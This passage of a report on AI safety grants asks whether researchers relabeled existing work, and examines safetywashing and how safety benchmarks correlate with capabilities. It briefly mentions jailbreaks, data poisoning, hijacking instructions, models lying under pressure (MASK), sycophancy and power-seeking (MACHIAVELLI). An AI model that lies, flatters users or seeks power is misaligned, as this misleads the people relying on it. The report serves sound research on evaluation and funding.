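These summaries describe the researchers' plans, not their earlier work, so they are weak evidence of continuity. *Science of Safe AI* provides better evidence. It says that most of the program's funded investigators have their roots in control theory, formal methods (the field that includes verification) or the study of computers that control physical machines. So most of the money seems to have gone to people from Marta's side of computer science. But someone with "roots" in a field may have continued the same research or left it behind.

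Two of the projects show in more detail how new work can develop from earlier work. No known source suggests that either team relabeled existing work.

*DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025), a set of slides about the project at the universities of Illinois and South Carolina, describes a vehicle with two kinds of controller. A learning controller drives until the vehicle is about to cross a safety boundary, when a simpler one with stronger guarantees takes over. Control engineers developed this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s, and the team wanted to extend it so that vehicles could adapt to unforeseen changes and hazards. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, notes that Xiaofeng Wang was once a postdoctoral researcher in Naira Hovakimyan's laboratory. Neither the method nor the collaboration was entirely new, but Simplex was always meant to keep machines safe,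 so the team did not need a new label to call this safety research. It matters more whether the researchers would have extended Simplex to learning systems without the grant.

Dinesh Jayaraman of the University of Pennsylvania presented work from another of the projects at the same 2025 workshop. *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners* (Jayaraman, 2025) describes a way to specify long tasks for robots that learn to act from camera images. The slides list safety constraints, stress tests and real robots under future work. This suggests that the team developed a general method for getting robots to complete tasks and planned to add safety later. That order is reasonable if the same notation can express both tasks and constraints, as Jayaraman suggests it can. The talk lasted five minutes and covered one paper, so it does not show what the rest of the project had achieved.

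The language of the awards is even less useful for identifying relabeled work. NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES", the program's initials, so every project carried the label. The abstract of a later award, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, opens with several sentences that closely follow the call. As with FLI's call, this isn't evidence that the research is old, because newcomers also borrow a funder's words, and NSF staff may have edited the abstract.

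NSF did not ask in any of its clauses whether the work would happen anyway. FLI had suggested in 2015 that a good candidate for its grants would be a poor candidate for NSF's, but NSF could hardly use that test itself. Some of the topics were already eligible for its ordinary grants. In an earlier letter to researchers, NSF had said that its existing Robust Intelligence program covered measures of uncertainty, systems that diagnose their own faults, and ways to ensure that systems behave properly after deployment. Proposals on these topics had to compete with everything else in that program, so NSF may still have used the 2023 call to fund projects that would have lost there, but the call gave reviewers no way to identify them.

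### Attacks and accidents

The exclusion of adversaries soon came under pressure. The 2025 workshop was also a meeting of the program's grantees, and its organizers wanted to broaden the program's scope, according to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. They invited researchers in machine learning theory and language processing, and made "Attacks and Defenses" one of four discussion topics. Participants discussed tampered training data and hidden instructions that hijack a model. They also counted resistance to adversaries as one of three kinds of safety, along with keeping a system within safe states and safety from the users' perspective.

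This resembles the struggle over the definition of nanotechnology, except that here insiders broadened the label. *Science of Safe AI* proposes an agenda for government funding, and researchers who write such agendas have an interest in including their own subjects. There are also good technical reasons to include attacks. Qi and colleagues define safety as preventing harm that a system does to the world, and security as protecting the system from malicious people. They argue that managing AI's risks requires both, because an attacker who defeats a system's protections can make it do harm. A fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses might occur every time if an attacker knows how to trigger it.

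The adversary clause excluded Ines's project as she first wrote it, but it also excluded research on whether people can talk a chatbot into helping them build a weapon. When a scope clause excludes a subject, it also excludes relevant new work on that subject.

### How private calls changed

Private funders also narrowed the subject of their calls over the same years. FLI's second round, in 2018, was about artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. In 2015 Marta could have called her proof a first step toward making such systems safe, but by 2018 she would have had to explain what it contributed to that problem.

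In 2021, Open Philanthropy asked for projects on deep learning in four directions: measuring risks, improving the human feedback used in training, understanding how networks work internally, and making AI truthful. Its staff also explained why they expected advanced systems to be dangerous, because they thought researchers who understood these views would do more fruitful work. The explanation helps sincere newcomers, but relabelers can also copy its argument. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, who shared about $14.5 million. Two worked on measuring risks, compared with seven each on human feedback and truthfulness. More academics may already have worked near those two subjects, but we can't tell from a list of recipients how many people applied in each direction.

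Open Philanthropy had become much more specific by 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest, covered 21 research areas and had a budget of roughly $40 million. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favorite areas and put a dagger next to three for which it would set a high bar, and it encouraged applicants with a choice to avoid those three. It acknowledged that the list favored areas its evaluators knew well.

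One of the daggers marks work on designing more transparent kinds of AI model. Open Philanthropy explains in a companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), that it set a high bar for this work because the topic had attracted more interest than its practical prospects justified, and because it thought it might "lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". If a funder doubts that it can recognize a relabeled project, raising the bar for the whole topic is a sensible precaution, though it also penalizes good proposals.

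The guide sets eligibility criteria for most areas, and some are difficult to meet by rewording. Researchers who want to make a model forget dangerous facts have to show that an expert with full access to the model cannot recover them. Open Philanthropy notes that this is stricter than how some people use the word "unlearning", so a project that only trains a model to refuse questions would not qualify. Researchers who use a model's internal workings to control or test it have to compare their method with the best methods that don't use them. Researchers could still submit a familiar technique under a new name, but it would have to perform well in that comparison to look useful.

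The first of the call's five groups of topics is adversarial machine learning, much of which NSF's clause would have excluded, and four of the group's five areas have stars. Open Philanthropy disagreed with NSF less than this suggests, because it wanted researchers to attack models mainly to find out how well developers can instill rules in them. In the area on "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules, it preferred work on violations that arise by accident to work on those that an attacker provokes.

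Open Philanthropy also limited that area to "competent" violations, in which a model effectively pursues a goal it should not have. It excluded mere mistakes because it expected developers to fix them anyway as they made models more capable. This goes further than NSF's by-product clause, which excluded research that improves standard performance but not research on failures that better performance would probably fix.

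As a result, the two funders would treat the same project quite differently.

| Project | NSF, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ines defends a road-sign program against altered pictures | Out of scope, because there is an adversary | Poor fit, because a misread sign is a mistake |
| A team tries to trick an AI agent into pursuing a harmful goal | Probably out of scope, for the same reason | Eligible and starred |
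| Marta verifies a robot with a neural network as its controller | In scope | Outside the 21 areas, so low priority |
| A team inspects a model's internal workings to find hidden faults | In scope if it supports a safety claim about a whole system | Eligible and starred if the team compares its method with outside tests |

A researcher free to choose between funders can therefore look for the call that fits their work with the least rewriting. Marta would go to NSF, and a specialist in attacks on language models would go to Open Philanthropy. Each might submit an honest proposal for work already under way.

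One criterion in the 2025 guide comes close to testing for additionality. For research on models that do more of their reasoning in readable text, Open Philanthropy wanted proposals to go further than companies already had reason to go. Reviewers can judge this by comparing a proposal with what companies have published, without guessing at anyone's motives. But the criterion concerns what the industry would do without the grant, so an academic who had planned for years to go beyond industry would meet it without changing anything.

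## Can the finished research show whether the label was deserved?

Finished research can show fairly well whether a project dealt with safety, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the researcher would have done the work anyway. Researchers have assessed relevance to safety by testing whether safety scores follow general ability and by sorting thousands of papers by subject. To measure whether a grant changed what researchers worked on, someone would have to compare grantees' papers before and after an award with those of similar scientists who got no money. Nobody appears to have done this for AI safety grants.

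### Safetywashing

The word "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which describes companies that exaggerate how much they help the environment. One person who worked in AI ethics recalled hearing it in that field in 2018. People worried about catastrophic risks later used it for AI companies that advertise their safety but do little to improve it. They disagree about whether it requires intent to mislead, and some fear that it will become an insult for anyone with a different view of safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) applies the word to the use of test scores in place of ethical standards.

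In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term more narrowly to mean presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. They name grant applications as one source of the problem, because researchers may describe work that mostly advances capabilities as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. But they examined tests, not grants, so they offer no evidence of how often this happens.

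Safetywashing and relabeling can occur separately. If Marta gave her old proof about the warehouse robot a new title, she would be relabeling it but not safetywashing, because the proof would not make robots more capable. A researcher who invented a new capabilities project to win a safety grant would be safetywashing without relabeling anything.

### Do safety scores just follow capabilities?

Researchers usually compare AI models with benchmarks, which are standard tests. If a safety benchmark gives better scores to any model that is generally more capable, a developer can train a larger model and announce progress in safety. Ren and colleagues checked for this in four steps:

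1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, language and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. A model's value on it is its capabilities score.
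3. They collected the same models' scores on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. This compares rankings: 1 means that both put the models in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

The table applies the method to five invented models.

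| Model | Knowledge | Math | Capabilities score | Truth quiz | Resisting attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | −1.6 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.4 | 45 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 0.0 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.9 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 55 | 2.1 | 70 | 50 |

When there are only two capability tests and their scores rise together, the method weights them equally. Model D is 0.71 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 0.61 above in math, so its combined score is (0.71 + 0.61) / √2, or about 0.9.

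The Spearman correlation for n models is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truth quiz ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score, except that B and C are swapped. The difference is one rank for each of those two models, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For resisting attacks, Σd² is 22 and the correlation is −0.1. A larger model would probably do better on the quiz, but there is no reason to expect it to resist attacks better.

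Ren and colleagues tested real models and found that about half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capabilities. They counted correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

| Field | Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | ANLI | Questions about short texts, written to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
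| Robustness | GCG | Harmful requests with computer-generated text added to get past a model's refusals | −0.28 |
| Robustness | ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that image programs find difficult | 0.98 |
| Robustness | PGD | Pictures with small, deliberately misleading changes | −0.42 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Preference for sentences that express stereotypes | 0.29 |
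| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous | Questions whose text does not settle the answer | −0.37 |
| Bias | BBQ, disambiguated | The same kind of question with the answer in the text | 0.77 |
| Ethics | ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Ethics | Sycophancy | Resisting the urge to repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For the two image benchmarks, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on ordinary pictures as the capabilities score.

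Robustness, bias and ethics each include some benchmarks that correlate with general capabilities and others that do not, so a field's name is not enough to tell whether work in it differs from capabilities research. More capable models recognize moral considerations more often, but they are also more likely to flatter the user. Ren and colleagues suspect that benchmarks of ethical knowledge correlate with capabilities more than benchmarks of behavior do, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

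The choice of score can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 percent. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model is right. Suppose one model always gives 50 percent confidence and is right half the time, and another always gives 90 percent and is right nine times out of ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a penalty of 0.25 and the second only 0.09, because the second is right more often. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and calibration error alone.

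### How reliable are the correlations?

A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's online summary, objected that newer models are usually more capable and have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. The reader added that choosing models with a lot of safety training could artificially lower a correlation. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and do not show cause and effect, but defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which problems will persist as models grow.

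Another reader pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure the size of the improvement. If the best model scores 52 and the worst 50, the scores may rank the models perfectly by capability, but the difference is too small for any company to advertise as a breakthrough.

The direction of a scale can also mislead. MACHIAVELLI uses text adventure games to test whether AI agents seek power and behave unethically. One version of *Safetywashing* gives the benchmark's correlation with capabilities as −0.50. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues report 0.48 and conclude that power-seeking declines as models become more capable. The two figures are so close in size that the team probably reversed the scale between versions, though the set of models also changed. Someone checking how a grantee's subject relates to capabilities could reach opposite conclusions depending on which version they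 read.

Small samples are another problem. If the 26 chat models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.29 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Many of them come from the same few developers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Among seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless behavior seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was only 0.02 among 18 models.

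They also found that one benchmark's correlation with capabilities depended on how they scored it. R-Judge asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe ones. The benchmark's official score has a worse flaw, because about 53 percent of the records are unsafe and a program that always answers "unsafe" therefore scores 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although all five can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

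Other follow-ups support the view that safety can be separate from capabilities. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from knowledge. They put a model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, then asked about the same fact without pressure to find out what the model believed. They counted a statement as a lie only if it contradicted that belief, so a sincere mistake counted as inaccuracy. Across 27 models, the correlation with the computing power used in training was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality.

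A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A grantee could make real progress on a benchmark that is unrelated to capabilities and still do little to prevent serious harm.

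### Why a high correlation is not evidence of relabeling

The correlation describes a benchmark across many models, so it can't show what one researcher contributed. Suppose a grantee makes model B in the invented example more truthful but no more capable, and its quiz score rises from 45 to 55. The ranking on the quiz stays the same, so the correlation is still 0.9. To judge the grantee's work, a funder should compare the same model with and without the new method, and check whether its capabilities changed. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be useful for comparing methods on a single model, but they think researchers too easily stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular.

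The relationship between a benchmark and model size can also change after a researcher chooses the benchmark. When TruthfulQA was new, larger models did worse on it because they had learned more human misconceptions. Later, even larger models reversed the trend. Someone who won a grant to work on truthfulness in 2021 could have chosen a problem that scale seemed to make worse, and three years later the same work could have looked like capabilities research.

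In the conference version of their paper, Ren and colleagues even call a high correlation a good outcome if the benchmark measures something that matters, because the problem may largely disappear as models improve. This is a reason to spend new grants elsewhere. It resembles low additionality, but across the whole industry, because other people will probably solve the problem whatever the grantee had planned.

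Ines's project shows that the test would detect relabeling poorly. She already trains image programs to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes, which is what PGD measures. If she submitted the same project under a new title, she would pass, because her benchmark would have a correlation of −0.42 with capabilities. If she instead changed direction and worked on photographs that are difficult without any tampering, she might fail, because her new benchmark might correlate almost perfectly with ordinary accuracy. The test cannot be applied to Marta's theorems, which have no benchmark score. Ren and colleagues also left out fields without well-established benchmarks, including research on making models more transparent.

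An audit of grantees would have to examine the claims in each paper. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses *Safetywashing* as a model for checking whether the evidence supports academic claims about what AI can do. A similar audit of papers funded by safety grants could find exaggerated claims of relevance to safety, but it would not show what the researchers would have done without the money.

### Sorting papers by content

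A funder can also ask what the papers are about. In 2026, a small project used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The classes were safety, which covered misalignment and risks from the most advanced AI; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

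The model counted 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety research.

| Conference year | Safety research as a share of the total | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

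The sharp rise in safety papers after 2023 has plausible explanations other than relabeling. Chatbots had recently come into wide use, and researchers could study how they fail without a safety grant. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text the project could retrieve, about 600 had a confirmed connection to a safety organization or funder on its list. That share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16 percent, in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from people with no known link to the specialized funders. They might still have chosen safety because it had become fashionable or because they hoped for a grant later.

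Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten, and FLI in eight. These counts are minimums, because the project searched only for listed names and could miss credits deep in an appendix. They are also of little use for judging the 2015 call, because most of its three-year grants would have ended around 2018, before the data begin, and Marta would probably publish her proofs at verification conferences.

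The people who ran the project acknowledge that the boundaries between safety and the neighboring classes are fuzzy. They published their instructions and the language model's reasons for each decision, so others can check its judgments. But they also had to define safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) disputes the common tendency to limit the field mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. A broader definition would move many papers on fairness and reliability into the safety class.

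If the language model wrongly put even 1 percent of the other papers into the safety class, about 535 entries would be false, almost a quarter of the total. The error rate was clearly lower in 2019, when the model classified only nine of 2,701 papers as safety research, but it could have risen since then as more authors began to mention safety in passing.

The main weakness in using the model to detect relabeling is that it used only titles and abstracts, the parts a relabeler would rewrite first. If Ines added a sentence about the dangers of advanced AI to her abstract, her paper might change class even though the experiments were the same. A useful check would be to classify each paper twice, once from its abstract and once from its methods and results alone. Papers classified as safety only from their abstracts would deserve a closer look, though some would be sincere attempts to explain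 why an old method matters for safety.

Classifying papers by subject can at best show whether they are relevant to AI safety, not whether they are useful. The acknowledgments show who helped fund a paper, but they don't show whether it could have been written without the money.

### Comparing papers before and after a grant

To estimate additionality, researchers would have to measure how far grantees' research topics shifted and how far they would have shifted anyway. The distance between a scientist's own earlier and later papers is more useful here than the distance Myers measured, which was between scientists and a funder's topics. *Become a better you* (2021) represents the topics of each set of papers as a list of numbers and calculates how far apart the two lists are. The study did this for more than 14,000 scientists, so the measurement itself is practical on a large scale.

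A simple version compares the share of a scientist's papers on each topic before and after a grant. Suppose 80 percent of Marta's papers in the three years before a grant are about controllers and 20 percent are about proof tools. Afterwards, 50 percent are about controllers, 20 percent about proof tools and 30 percent about self-modifying programs. She has moved 30 percent of her work to a new topic. The distance would be the same if the new topic were computer games, so the researchers would also have to check whether she had moved toward safety.

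Anyone judging the label by the finished research should probably leave out papers from the first year after the award. The work behind them may have been finished before the money arrived, as it probably was for the 2015 paper by Hsu, Achim and Ermon.

Scientists change topics without grants too, so the study needs a control group, which could be similar scientists with different funding. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared investigators funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, which had shorter review cycles and less tolerance for failure. They weighted the groups to make them more alike and compared how each changed over time. The institute's investigators changed direction in ways that suggested the program had led them to explore new subjects. This is evidence that the terms of a grant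 can affect what scientists study, but both groups had funding, so the comparison does not show what would have happened without any.

Applicants who narrowly missed a grant are a better comparison. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists whose NIH applications fell just above or just below the funding line. Before the decision, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on everything the researchers measured. Applicants who just missed funding but stayed in the system later wrote papers with more impact than those who were just funded. The researchers found that changes of research direction did not explain this advantage.

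In the 2015 AI safety call, FLI turned down about 38 finalists, who could serve as a control group for the 37 winners. Suppose, using invented figures, that the winners moved 30 percent of their work to safety topics and the rejected finalists moved 22 percent. If both groups had been changing at the same rate before the call, the grants would account for about 8 percentage points. But if individual scientists typically differed from the average by 20 points, a study of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more. Even a careful study of the 2015 grants could therefore miss a modest effect.

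The researchers would need the names of the unsuccessful finalists, which FLI does not appear to have published. They would also have to follow applicants who left research. In the NIH study, a near miss predicted more than a 10 percent chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's system. If the unsuccessful safety applicants who left were the least interested in safety, those who remained would look more committed than the original group, and the researchers would underestimate the grants' effect.

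The call itself may also have led unsuccessful applicants to change direction, as Mancuso and Broström's results from Sweden suggest can happen. Comparing them with winners would then miss that effect. The study would need a second control group of similar scientists who never applied, although applicants may already be more interested in the subject.

Because relabeling changes the wording of papers, the researchers should also compare the works each scientist cites, the methods used and the problems solved. If Marta's abstracts moved toward AI safety while her references and theorems stayed the same, it would be reasonable to suspect relabeling. If her references and theorems also moved toward safety, and all three moved further than those of the unsuccessful finalists, the grant probably changed the direction of her research, though the new direction might still be useless for safety.

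## Is work on robustness, verification and fairness safety research whatever its motive?

Much work on robustness, verification and fairness is safety research under a broad definition, so some researchers who used the word "safety" in their 2015 proposals may have described their existing work accurately. But their grants could still have paid for research that would have happened anyway. People who define AI safety as preventing catastrophes from very advanced AI count much less of this work, and they disagree about which fields to include.

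### An estimate of unlabeled safety work

Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate how much academics contribute to AI safety through work they don't call AI safety. Earlier estimates had described the field as tiny. One counted fewer than 100 people, and another, which measured spending, explicitly excluded anyone who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons. Leech, then a doctoral student, thought such figures missed a lot of useful research, and he counted anything that helps people control artificial general intelligence.

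His argument depends on two overlaps. Some research on capabilities also makes present systems safer, because a program that noise cannot confuse is both a better product and a less dangerous one. And some research on the safety of present systems will also help with much more advanced ones. Leech combined these in a formula:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that concerns capabilities, and S is the share that concerns short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety. The size of the hidden contribution is the relevant share multiplied by the number of researchers. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then applied a deliberately harsh discount, treating this adjacent work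 as 80 percent less effective, unit for unit, than work aimed directly at advanced AI.

Suppose there are 90,000 researchers, and take invented values of 90 percent for C, 2 percent for S, 5 percent for CS and 10 percent for SL. Capabilities research then contributes 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.45 percent of the field, and short-term safety research contributes 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 percent. The total of 0.65 percent is equivalent to 585 researchers, or 117 after the discount. Leech cites a review of safety research from 2019 that covered about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or close to effective altruism. With these numbers, academics who were not trying to work on the problem would have contributed about as much as the people who were.

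The result changes a great deal with either overlap.

| Assumption changed | Relevant researchers | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 585 | 117 |
| SL is 1% instead of 10% | 59 | 12 |
| SL is 30% instead of 10% | 1,755 | 351 |
| CS is 1% instead of 5% | 261 | 52 |
| CS is 20% instead of 5% | 1,800 | 360 |

SL multiplies both halves of the formula, so making it ten times smaller makes the answer ten times smaller. It is also the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on how closely future systems will resemble present ones. Leech acknowledged that if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, the relevance of mainstream work would be close to zero. He was confident that academics made a notable contribution but had little confidence in his particular estimates.

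Under the original assumptions, capabilities researchers produce more than two-thirds of the relevant work, and few safety funders would want to support them. The percentages are also averages, so a funder reading Marta's proposal can't use the formula to determine whether her proof is among the 10 percent of short-term safety research that will help later.

Leech wanted to show that AI safety was less neglected than people thought, though he still considered it highly neglected relative to its importance. If he was right, hundreds of academics would already be doing relevant work without safety grants, and most would presumably continue, so a funder has less reason to pay for relabeled projects.

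### Does motive matter?

Leech published his essay on a forum for effective altruists, where several readers thought he had made academia look too useful. One commenter, Buck, gave Leech roughly a 30 percent chance of being about right, but thought it more likely that he should have discounted academic work more. Buck argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, so people who are trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems.

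Buck guessed that dedicated safety researchers did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by its value. If the 110 dedicated researchers in the example above did 70 percent, the academics' 30 percent would equal the work of about 47 dedicated researchers. Reducing 585 to 47 requires a discount of 92 percent. Buck also noticed that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, and he named two from the dedicated field in 2019 that he considered more significant. Leech replied that his nine were only examples he had come across.

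Ben Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours agreed with Leech's main point but said that it applies to most causes. Another commenter gave the example of animal welfare, which remains neglected even though a huge number of academics study animals. This is a good objection to the idea that large neighboring fields should lower AI safety's rank among causes, but it is less relevant to whether a particular robustness project deserves a safety grant.

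A commenter who signed as Vojta asked how much less useful work on a relevant topic will be if the researcher doesn't know that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Vojta thought the loss might be only 10 percent but would not have been very surprised by 98 percent. In the example, the academics would contribute as much as 527 dedicated researchers if the loss were 10 percent, and as much as 12 if it were 98 percent.

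Motive matters because it affects which theorem a researcher proves next. Suppose Marta has proved that one robot always stops in time. If she mainly wants to publish in her field, she might extend the proof to ten robots that share a warehouse. If she is worried about advanced AI, she might ask whether a controller that learns could get around the proof's assumptions. The finished theorem is just as true and valuable whatever her motive, but a grant pays for her next three years of work, which could depend heavily on it.

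Vojta concluded that funders should not ignore academia, because persuading academics to work on the problem for the right reasons could bring large gains. Open Philanthropy had defended the 2015 call on similar grounds. Another reader suggested some of FLI's 2015 grantees as further examples of academics outside effective altruism whose research might be relevant. The same grants can therefore support both Leech's argument and a concern about relabeling.

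The discussion also includes a rare direct claim that relabeling had happened, from a commenter who argued that verification could not yet help much with AI safety because nobody knows how to write a formal specification for "doesn't manipulate us". The commenter said that applying such methods to AI was partly a way to win money and prestige, and claimed to know of people in France who had received AI funding for a project that was useless for AI. The anecdote has no names or details, and it concerns AI funding in general rather than safety funding. Another reader replied that researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were working to combine verification with AI safety, and that Paul Christiano had suggested it could help avoid catastrophes. The critic then conceded that verification might become useful once researchers had worked out what to specify.

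### Safety as ordinary engineering

Another argument for the broad label does not depend on advanced AI. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technologies such as aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. They object to defining the field by existential risk because that definition may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt predictions of catastrophe against safety measures in general.

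They supported this with a systematic review. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms such as "machine learning" with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers to find more. From nearly 2,800 results, they selected 383 papers and recorded which risks each one addressed, sometimes more than one.

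| Risk | Papers |
|---|---|
| Noisy or unusual data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring, including systems nobody can interpret | 72 |
| Badly specified systems | 66 |
| Lack of control, including goals that conflict with human preferences | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration by systems that learn from trial and error | 54 |
| Deliberate attacks | 49 |
| Conditions that change over time | 47 |
| Undesirable behavior, such as resisting correction | 20 |

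Most of these topics would be familiar to a reliability engineer or control systems specialist. If the list represents AI safety, researchers in robustness and verification did not need to relabel their work in 2015, because they already belonged to the field.

However, the method partly determined this result. A search for "robust" will find robustness papers, but it could not show whether those papers belong in AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers that did not state a clear need for safe AI, so their count depended on the motives researchers expressed. The search would probably miss Marta's theorems under their original title but find them if she relabeled the paper, and the reviewers might well keep it.

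*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, offers a more exact definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. The harm can be a biased decision, a loss of privacy or a catastrophe. The definition is very broad, but it still depends on purpose. Making an image program more robust is safety research if the team aims to prevent crashes, but not if it only wants to win a competition, even if the code is the same.

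A funder can read the aim stated in a proposal but may not be able to tell whether it is the researcher's own. Harding and Kirk-Giannini wanted to know which concept of AI safety would be best for setting research priorities and deciding whom governments should consult, and were not trying to solve this problem. Under their definition, a researcher who has always wanted to prevent harm can honestly adopt the word "safety" at any time, even right after a funder offers money for safety research.

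### The case for a narrow definition

People who prefer a narrow definition can accept that ordinary robustness research prevents harm, but they worry about where the money goes. If a donor gives $1 million to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and a broad definition lets the money fund problems that companies would solve anyway, the harder problem of preventing the catastrophe gets nothing, and the donor may believe that someone is working on it.

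Andrew Critch made much of this argument in a 2020 essay that compared fields of AI research by how much they help with "existential safety", meaning preventing harms at least as bad as human extinction. He gave robustness to changing conditions 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. He thought technology companies would always have strong reasons to fund this research, because they cannot sell unreliable products. One of Leech's readers, who was helping to bring AI into hospital radiology clinics, described the same incentive. That reader's team had to build extra programs to detect unusual images and check that each scan showed the right body part, because the diagnostic software could not handle these problems itself.

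More robustness research also cannot make up for a lack of alignment research if an advanced system needs both. Suppose such a system has a 90 percent chance of being robust and, independently, a 10 percent chance of being aligned. The chance that it is both is 9 percent. Making robustness certain would raise this only to 10 percent, while raising the chance of alignment to 20 percent would double it to 18 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters if a broad label attracts most of the money to the part that is already going well. In the review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, more papers dealt with noisy or unusual data than with lack of control and undesirable behavior combined.

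Research in the older fields can also make AI more capable. One of Leech's readers argued that work by dedicated safety researchers almost always helps safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream research is neutral or helps capabilities more. If that is right, funding some relabeled projects could do more harm than good for safety. The reader asked for counterexamples and did not claim to have checked.

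These are good reasons for a funder to avoid ordinary robustness work, but they do not lead to agreement on what belongs in the field. Critch gave learning human preferences, a central topic in alignment, 1 out of 10, the same score as robustness. He thought progress in alignment would mostly help companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. He gave fairness 6 and interpretability, the study of how to make a system's reasoning understandable, 8. Governments find it easier to demand something of companies once researchers have shown that it is technically possible, and he thought fairness research was getting governments into the habit of making such demands. Critch called his scores entirely subjective, and many alignment researchers would reverse them. But they show that someone whose main concern is extinction could prefer a fairness grant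 to an alignment grant.

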